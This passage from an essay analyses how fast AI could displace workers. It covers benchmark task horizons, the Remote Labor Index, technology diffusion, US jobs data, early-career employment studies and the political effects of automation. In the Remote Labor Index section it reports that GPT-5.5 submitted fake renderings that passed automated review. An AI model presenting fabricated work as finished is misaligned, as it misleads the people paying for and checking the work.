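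Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI's time horizons (the length of tasks it can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's, for the same models. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 12 minutes. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they do on benchmarks, they would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, which would make the lag increase over time.

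One criticism Naam addresses is that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests that staff make are impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks, so the 12-minute figure may be too low. Still, a firm that wants to cut staff needs an agent that can handle the requests it actually gets, including badly specified ones.

### Tests on paid work and office tasks

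The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to what an employer would want to know. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the design. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and were worth more than $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

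In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the July improvement came from the setup around the model. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But AI could not replace the human reviewers. Automated reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, and in one 3D project GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the 3D model. An employer who buys such an agent therefore still has to pay someone to check its work.

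In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $930, well above the human price of $600. At the 41.3% success rate, the same budget works out to about $360 per accepted project. These figures leave out the cost of checking the work and redoing the failures. Even so, better reliability alone can take AI from more expensive than a freelancer to less expensive within four months, even if computing prices don't fall.

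Progress on ordinary office tasks looks more gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output from people experienced in the work. They drew the tasks from more than 6,000 entries in the Labor Department's occupational database. They counted an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. In their data, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. Under the relationship they estimate from METR's original data, the same change would lower it to about 34%.

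That slope affects how much warning workers get. If it is steep, models quickly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at tasks of a given length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. They instead found a rising tide, with success rates improving by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on both short and long tasks. Leading models succeeded on 90-minute tasks 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed on most of the tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

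Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments have several years to prepare. Their test was easy in some ways, because each prompt contained all the necessary information and the models didn't have to open files or talk to anyone. The Remote Labor Index required agents to work with files, and its scores rose much faster.

### Cheaper models and automated research

Computing costs might make a new AI capability too expensive for routine use at first, but probably not for more than a year or two. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the estimated rate, a task that costs $10 in November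 2026 would cost 6 cents two years later. Some other costs of adopting AI, such as rewriting an insurer's procedures, don't fall in the same way.

AI may also be speeding up its own development by doing more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said that month that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

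METR studied the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic with unusual access to the company. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speedup (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

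The automation is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If other research has to wait for that kind of coding, faster progress on the other tasks will speed up research less than the averages suggest.

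### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies from the past two centuries, from steamships to the internet. Across 166 countries, the average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years. This average can't be applied directly to AI in the United States, because it includes poor countries that waited generations for a technology, and because newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. But the lag ends when a country first uses a technology, so it leaves out the additional time the technology takes to spread through the economy.

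Electrification is a closer comparison. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) examines why factories took so long to benefit from electric power. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly two decades later, and the big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

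Electric motors worked long before then. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the same layout and saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of production and put them in lighter, single-story buildings. Owners had little reason to tear down a usable factory, and much of the improvement came only when new ones were built.

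In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue partly from this history that the transition will take decades. They add that AI spreads most slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

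Their later writing clarifies this argument more than it weakens it. Their September 2025 guide to the essay explains that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise. The 2024 figure for working hours is now too old to be of much use in measuring adoption.

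### Can AI agents skip the slow part?

People who expect fast displacement reply that software needs no new wiring, and AI agents may not need new workflows either. An agent can use the same claims software as a clerk, and it can learn the existing workflow from the procedures manual and thousands of old cases. A company can also get agents through an update to an office suite or cloud service it already pays for, from a supplier its lawyers and security staff have already approved. A new competitor could start with agents and a handful of people, with no old department to reorganize.

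This argument is a good reply to the part of the historical lag that came from buildings and machines. But companies still have to settle who is liable for a wrong answer and get regulators and customers to accept the change. And like the single large motor in the old factory, agents that copy an existing workflow may save some labor but leave most of the gain unrealized until the work is reorganized.

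Programming is probably the fairest early test of the reply, because the work is digital, the tools fit into software that developers already use, and programmers can test much of the output automatically. If adoption delays persist in programming, they should be longer in insurance or medicine.

Two studies from 2026 show fast adoption and a much smaller effect on finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September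 2026).

A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose coding takes a share *f* of the work behind a release, AI makes it *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

A 180% increase means *k* = 2.8. To get 30% more releases, *f* must be about 0.36, so coding would be a little over a third of the work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and getting approval would still take time. These numbers are rough, since 180% is the top of the range and a developer may have no reason to publish more often.

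The studies are evidence against AI reorganizing a whole industry within months. They are weaker evidence for a delay of decades, because agents are starting to do the reviewing and testing too. For office work that is already digital, a reasonable guess is that most jobs would disappear three to ten years after a system can do them cheaply and reliably. Heavily regulated work could take longer. If such systems arrive for routine office work in 2029, most of the displacement would come between 2032 and 2039. This estimate is based on a few imperfect comparisons and assumes that automating the tasks eliminates the jobs, which it often won't.

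### When automating tasks destroys jobs

A task that AI can't do may protect the whole job. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the output is only as good as the worst step. If an AI agent handles nine steps of an insurance claim perfectly but often gets the tenth wrong, the insurer still needs someone who understands the claim. That person may become more valuable, since each hour of their work completes more claims.

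When every step of a job must be right, steady gains in AI's accuracy can also produce what looks like a sudden jump in the share of work it completes. Suppose a job has ten such steps and errors are independent. If AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes only 2.8% of cases without human help. At 88% per step it completes 28%, and at 97% it completes 74%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% for 2030. The same arithmetic may help explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index, which requires complete projects, jumped while ratings of single office tasks rose by several points a year.

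Demand matters too, as in the example of lawyers who become ten times as productive. If AI does a share *s* of the work at negligible cost and competition passes the savings on to customers, the same calculation, with η again the price elasticity of demand, gives employment relative to its starting level as

$$\frac{L(s)}{L(0)} = (1-s)^{\,1-\eta} \quad \text{for } s < 1$$

When η is below 1, automation destroys jobs, but often slowly. Some evidence suggests that demand for freelance work is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects, although this can happen while other kinds of freelance work shrink. The flat downloads in the programming study suggest that demand for software, at least, may not grow as fast as supply.

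The formula stops working at *s* = 1. Once AI does every task in a job, extra demand creates work only for AI. This is the main limitation of Amodei's argument from the Jevons paradox, which applies to a job that is 90% automated but not to one fully automated.

Mertens and colleagues note that wages may also rise or fall depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required. If AI takes over the routine parts of a job, the remaining work may demand more skill and pay better. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall without any layoffs.

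### Nine quiet years and a sudden tenth

An imaginary occupation consists of 100,000 tax advisers for small businesses. Serving a client takes ten tasks of equal length, from sorting receipts to meeting the client and signing the return. AI learns to do one more task each year, every firm adopts it immediately, and η is 0.9, so demand grows almost fast enough to keep everyone employed.

| Year | Tasks done by AI | Human work per client | Clients, relative to the start | Advisers employed |
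|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 1.4 | 96,500 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 1.9 | 93,300 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 3.0 | 88,700 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 7.9 | 79,400 |
| 10 | 10 | None | Depends on AI's cost | 0 |

Over nine years the occupation loses about 20,600 jobs, or 2,300 a year, which retirements alone could absorb. In the tenth year it loses 79,400. An economist who studied these advisers in year nine would find that AI did 90% of their original tasks but had caused only mild job losses, and might reasonably conclude that fears of mass displacement were exaggerated. For the same reason, stable employment figures in 2026 are only modest evidence about what will happen in 2030.

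In reality, firms wouldn't all adopt at once, but automation of the last task might spread faster than automation of the earlier ones. By year nine, firms would already have connected AI to their records and changed their procedures, so automating the last task could take only a software update. This possibility is the best argument for the short end of the three-to-ten-year range.

The best argument for a long timeline is that there is usually a reason why the last task in a job hasn't been automated. Clients may want to talk to a person, or the law may require a licensed adviser to sign the tax return. A legislature can keep such a rule for as long as it likes, no matter how long a task the latest model can complete. Such rules would preserve some jobs, but not all 79,400 if each signature takes only a minute.

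The effect on the country depends on how many occupations reach this point at the same time. Suppose half of Yang's 70 million white-collar jobs eventually disappear. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be 1.75 million jobs a year, about the number of workers American employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. Over three years, it would be nearly 12 million a year, and a laid-off tax adviser couldn't count on finding a related office job, because many of those would be disappearing too.

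## What the American labor market shows so far

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labor force shrank by about a million people over the year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who found the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another who found it "shockingly weak".

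### How unemployment can fall while hiring stalls

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 274.6 million | 275.8 million | +1.17 million |
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million | −0.12 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | −0.91 million |
| Outside the labor force | 103.1 million | 105.3 million | +2.20 million |
| Labor force participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% | −0.7 points |

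By this count, slightly fewer people had jobs than a year earlier. Unemployment fell only because the number of people neither working nor looking for work grew by 2.2 million. If participation had stayed at its 2025 level and all the extra people in the labor force had been looking for jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.0%.

That is an upper limit on the hidden damage, and probably well above the real figure. Many of the 2.2 million are retirees, and only 328,000 people said in the survey that they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Participation has barely changed since January, when the Bureau normally introduces new population estimates, so part of the drop may reflect a change in the estimates rather than in how many people are working or looking for work. The separate survey of employers shows an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the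 12 months before November, so the two surveys give different answers on whether the country added jobs.

Break-even job growth is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. New graduates and immigrants raise it, and retirements lower it. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Dallas Fed estimate that break-even growth peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and averaged about −3,000 in late 2025, mostly because immigration collapsed. Other estimates in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) range from 5,000 (Federal Reserve Board staff) to 77,000 (Kansas City Fed).

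The number of unemployed people changes each month by roughly the break-even figure minus actual job growth. With job growth of 67,000 and a break-even figure of 250,000, unemployment would rise by 183,000 people a month, enough to raise the unemployment rate by more than a percentage point a year. With a break-even figure of 20,000, a joint estimate by the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, the same job growth would lower unemployment by 47,000 people a month.

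Weak payroll growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing workers, since it would also occur if fewer people were looking for work. Low unemployment is also weaker evidence against displacement than it used to be. Bank of America's researchers think break-even job growth has fallen by about 55,000 a month since 2024, so AI could have removed about 660,000 jobs a year without raising the unemployment rate. The Dallas Fed estimates a much larger drop since 2023, which would raise that figure to about 3 million jobs a year. Either drop could hide the beginning of displacement, but not the ten million or more additional unemployed in Amodei's forecast.

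Lower immigration also wouldn't hide AI layoffs among office workers, because the openings it leaves are in jobs like roofing, which don't suit a laid-off paralegal. If AI were pushing large numbers of office workers out of their jobs, unemployment among college graduates should be rising, but it fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year.

The labor market has a few weak spots. Finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, a bit over 1% of the industry, and insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row, according to a Glassdoor economist in Carbonaro (2026), *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Among unemployed people, 28% have been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. Employers are firing few people but also hiring few, which is hardest on anyone who doesn't have a job yet.

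### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported a 13% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their 2026 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026.

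They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They rank occupations by exposure, using the 2023 benchmark, and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall relative to less exposed peers is

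$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The increase from 13% to 19% exaggerates how much the gap has widened, because the 13% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs leave or lose them less often than in 2022. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Where people use it mainly to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge picked up on the job, which beginners have less of.

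Controlling for rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Controlling for education changes it more. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts that to 9 points, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the adjusted result is no longer statistically significant. The graduate job market may have some other problem, such as the pandemic's effect on schooling. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because the work that graduates learn to do is the work AI is good at. The payroll data can't separate these explanations.

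The timing is ambiguous too. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026) finds that the decline began before the technology was in wide use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. They attribute 13 points of a relative decline of about 30 since mid-2020 to the end of that boom. A simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, but the other 17 points took these workers below their 2018–2019 position, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

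ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the second figure could be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did well in the national survey. So the finding looks solid for private office work but doubtful for young Americans as a whole.

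Even taken at face value, the shortfall is small compared with the forecasts. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22–25 have jobs. If 57% of them started out in the two most exposed groups, as in the ADP sample, a 19% shortfall comes to about 1.4 million jobs, less than 1% of the labor force. Some of the people who would have filled those jobs are working elsewhere.

### Do employers who adopt AI hire fewer people?

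If AI is behind the drop in junior hiring, the drop should be larger at firms that use AI. The ADP records don't identify the firms, so the best test comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours through December 2024, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

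They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent that time on other tasks at work. Employment has also weakened for young Danes in exposed occupations, much as it has in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut junior hiring no more than other workplaces.

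This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early-career decline, but it has some weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is between more AI use and less. AI might also lead a firm that hasn't adopted it to stop hiring juniors, either because the firm expects to need fewer of them soon or because it is losing customers to a competitor that has adopted AI. The biggest limitation is that the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work without supervision, so they are evidence about chatbots but very weak evidence about what employers were buying in late 2026.

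Employer surveys show a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, the economist Steven Davis and others, documents widespread adoption but little perceived effect on employment, according to Humlum and Vestergaard.

American government records give more support to the Stanford result. A 2026 Census Bureau paper by Tucker finds a 12.4% decline for 22–24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). In California, a study of unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe that study as broadly consistent with their findings, although their payroll records show less hiring and no increase in departures. The California result matters because layoffs of established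 professionals would be more disruptive than slow hiring of graduates.

### Why unemployment among exposed workers hasn't risen

National surveys show no sign that AI is displacing workers. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Gimbel and colleagues, found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change began before AI was in wide use. It also found no growth in the share of unemployed people who came from jobs exposed to AI, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* explains. By mid-2026, the Budget Lab's tracking still found stable turnover and no increase in how long people from exposed jobs stayed unemployed, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

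Peter McCrory's July 2026 analysis for Anthropic reached the same conclusion with better data on what people use AI for. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among workers whose jobs contain few. Lichtenberg reports his other evidence, including about as many job openings as unemployed people and an employment rate for people of prime working age near its highest in decades. That rate leaves out most retirees, so aging can't explain it. McCrory attributes this stability to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's database consists entirely of tasks Claude can handle, and someone has to catch its mistakes. He wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

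McCrory could be right about unemployment while the Stanford group is right about hiring. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who wants to be a programmer but has never worked has no occupation in the survey, and one who waited tables during college counts as an unemployed waiter, so neither adds to unemployment among programmers. Tracking unemployment by occupation therefore captures layoffs but misses most of the people who were never hired, the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues say is losing out.

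The national survey is too small to settle whether young workers are being hired less often into jobs exposed to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks moves from not working into the most exposed jobs. For people aged 22–25, the rate was 2.65% a month, and it barely changed relative to workers aged 30–49. But the standard error was 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate could have fallen by a quarter without being detected.

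### What the estimate of 11 million workers measures

In September 2026 Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, reported a new estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey. In the original report, *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) use a model to estimate that 11 million workers, about 7% of employees, would have to change occupation by 2035 because demand for their current one is shrinking. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending mainly on how fast companies automate. The estimate is not a count of people who will become unemployed, and it covers other kinds of automation and long-term economic trends as well as AI.

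In the same model, automation removes work equivalent to 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere creates demand for more than 40 million. Most of that shift happens within occupations, as workers stay in the same occupation but do different work. In McKinsey's base case, the country ends up with more jobs than it has now, and the 11 million are the people who would have to change fields to get one.

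Spread evenly to 2035, the 11 million would be around 100,000 people a month, compared with the 1.75 million whom American employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. But only about one in seven of the 11 million could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and almost half would face large skill gaps, take lower pay or need new credentials. Unlike the indebted young lawyers in Yang's predictions, workers in the declining jobs are mostly in office support, retail and transportation, and more than 70% of those jobs are in the bottom 40% of the pay scale.

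The estimate is compatible with almost any unemployment rate. The rate would hardly change if people switched occupations within a few weeks, but it would rise by about 3 percentage points by 2035 if half of the 11 million never found another job and kept looking.

### Amodei's forecast after 18 months

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI "could" push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Because he said only "could", no outcome can strictly refute the forecast, but we can still judge how likely it looks now. Unemployment was still a little over 4% one year later and has fallen since, so the fastest version of the scenario did not happen.

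The window closes in May 2030, 42 months after the November 2026 figures. Getting from 4.0% to 10% in that time takes an average rise of 0.14 percentage points a month, which means about 240,000 more unemployed people every month. Getting to 20% takes 0.38 points and 650,000 people. Each month of flat unemployment raises the required pace:

| Unemployment stays at 4% until | Months left | Monthly rise needed to reach 10% | Monthly rise needed to reach 20% |
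|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 42 | 0.14 points (240,000 people) | 0.38 points (650,000 people) |
| November 2027 | 30 | 0.20 points (340,000 people) | 0.53 points (910,000 people) |
| November 2028 | 18 | 0.33 points (570,000 people) | 0.89 points (1.5 million people) |

These figures are based on a constant labor force of 170.5 million, with everyone who loses a job still looking for work. If some stop looking, more people would have to lose their jobs to produce the same unemployment rate.

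Unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.6% in November 2025, according to Haver Analytics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised the second figure to 4.5%, which makes the rise 0.035 points a month. Unemployment would have to rise four times as fast to reach Amodei's lower bound, and eleven times as fast to reach his upper bound. In the recession that began in December 2007, it went from 5% to 10% in 22 months, or 0.23 points a month. Unemployment could rise more slowly than that and still reach the lower bound, but the rise would have to last nearly twice as long, without the recovery that normally follows.

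Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs is closer to coming true than his claim about unemployment. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations, a crude proxy for entry-level white-collar staff, widened by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. It would have to widen nearly twice as fast to reach the half he warned of. AI progress has sped up enough in 2026 to make this easy to imagine. Even then, unemployment would probably stay below 10%.

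The scenario now depends on a sharp change in the next three and a half years, with job losses spreading to experienced staff. The tax adviser example shows how that could happen after a long quiet period. The 2026 data show no sign that it has begun, though they don't rule it out. An unemployment rate of 10% by May 2030 looks unlikely, and 20% very unlikely.

Unemployment in 2027 will be an early check on whether the rate is on course for 10%. If it rose in a straight line to 10%, it would average about 5.1% in 2027 and end the year near 5.9%. Carbonaro collects lower forecasts for 2027: 4.1% from J.P. Morgan, 4.3% from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters and 4.5% from the Congressional Budget Office.

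### Which numbers would move first

The statistics that come out fastest are mostly the least informative about AI. Weekly claims for unemployment insurance would show a wave of layoffs almost at once, but a graduate who has never had a job generally can't file a claim. The Census Bureau's large surveys can distinguish young accountants from young nurses, but their results come out about a year later. The delays below are approximate.

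| Indicator | Sign of displacement | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unemployment insurance claims | Claims rise among office workers while construction and factories are stable | 1–2 weeks; months for a breakdown by occupation | Misses people who never got hired |
| Unemployment rate of college graduates | Several monthly rises in a row | 1 week after the month ends, then 3–6 months to be sure | Misses people who stop looking |
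| Payroll records by age and occupation | The gap spreads from workers in their early 20s to those over 30 | 1–2 months, then up to a year to establish a trend | Covers one company's clients |
| Share of unemployed people out of work for 27 weeks or more | A rising share comes from exposed occupations | At least 6 months after the job loss | Also rises in any long slump |
| Census Bureau employer records | Hiring of young people falls most in exposed industries | About 9–12 months | No data on occupation |
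| American Community Survey | Employment falls in exposed occupations nationwide | 9–21 months | Too late to serve as a warning |

Job advertisements might give an even earlier sign, but they have become less reliable because AI makes it easy to post openings that nobody intends to fill.

Payroll records are the most useful compromise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) includes a dashboard that repeats the early-career analysis every month, so researchers should notice a new decline sooner than they noticed the first. On the firm-adjusted measure, the first decline became statistically detectable only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and nobody published it until August 2025.

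A recession would make AI's effect harder to identify, because firms often automate when sales fall. But ordinary recessions hit construction and manufacturing hard, so if unemployment rises among graduates while builders and factories keep hiring, that would point to AI. The rate at which people leave or lose jobs exposed to AI has fallen since 2022. If it rises while few people are quitting, employers have moved from not hiring beginners to dismissing existing staff. Unemployment insurance claims would show this change within weeks, but only after the first layoffs.

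## How job loss turns into political instability

Several steps separate a surge in unemployment claims from radical disruption, and most forecasts that disruption will come soon leave them out. Nobody has been able to study mass displacement by AI, but economists have measured how politics changed after factory robots, Chinese imports, threshing machines and banking crises. They have good evidence about the effects on voting, reasonable evidence about riots and little evidence about the collapse of governments.

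### What robots and imports did to elections

Industrial robots are the closest American precedent. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties with each area's exposure to new robots between 2011 and 2015. They estimated exposure from each area's mix of industries and how many robots those industries were buying nationwide. Because other recent misfortunes could also have turned an area toward Trump, they repeated the analysis using each area's 1980 mix of industries. For a county with average exposure, their preferred estimate is a Republican gain of about 1.1 percentage points of the two-party vote.

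They then subtracted this effect from the 2016 result and estimated that, with 95% less growth in robot exposure, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But her estimated margin in Pennsylvania is 0.01% of the vote, roughly 600 ballots, and she would have lost the election without that state. A simpler comparison of counties within the same state gives an effect less than half as large. Robots probably helped Trump, but it's much less certain that they decided the election.

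Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, found a similar pattern in 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured robot adoption over the two years before each vote and compared regions of the same country in the same election. Because a local boom might affect both robot purchases and votes, they predicted each industry's purchases from what the same industry bought in other countries. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots raised the radical right's share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of its 5.7% average.

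Parties of the left gained nothing, although they usually advocate redistribution to people who lose out. In survey data on about 100,000 voters, the people most exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), a later version of the work, reports that the link between exposure to automation and radical-right support remains after controlling for nativism, fear of losing status and attitudes to globalization.

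Job losses from automation can cause political instability even if voters don't blame the machines. Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people proposed laying off more immigrant workers when a company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was simply restructuring. A backlash caused by AI could therefore look like a backlash against something else, and polls about AI might miss it.

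Congress changed more slowly after the surge in Chinese imports. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) isolated the growth caused by changes inside China and compared American districts by how exposed their industries were to it. The effect on which party won House seats became statistically significant only in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. By 2016, a heavily exposed district was 13 percentage points more likely than a lightly exposed one to elect a conservative Republican, although that estimate is fairly imprecise. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, the same shock helped liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground both there and in majority-white counties.

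Presidential voting shifted sooner than congressional voting. By 2008, counties more exposed to trade had moved about one point toward the Republicans relative to less exposed counties, and that shift remained in 2016. The slower response in Congress may have had as much to do with the candidates as with the voters, since the Tea Party only emerged in 2009. The 2008 financial crisis also fell in the middle of the nine-year period, so it is hard to interpret the change over those years as a reaction to trade alone.

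These studies are strong evidence that displacement can bring about Level 1 within one or two elections, since a point or two decides many American contests. They don't show how voters would respond to a far larger shock. Automation eliminated an estimated 400,000 American jobs between 1990 and 2007, according to Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025). Unemployment of 10% would put about ten million more people out of work, 25 times as many, in a much shorter time. The studies also compare places that a shock hit hard with places that it hit less, so they can't detect a change in mood that affects the whole country equally.

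### When people riot

The best-measured case of violence against labor-saving machines is the Swing riots in England. Threshing, the work of separating grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. The threshing machine was invented in 1786, and farmers began to adopt it faster after 1810. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began rioting. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities followed across 45 counties before the army put the movement down.

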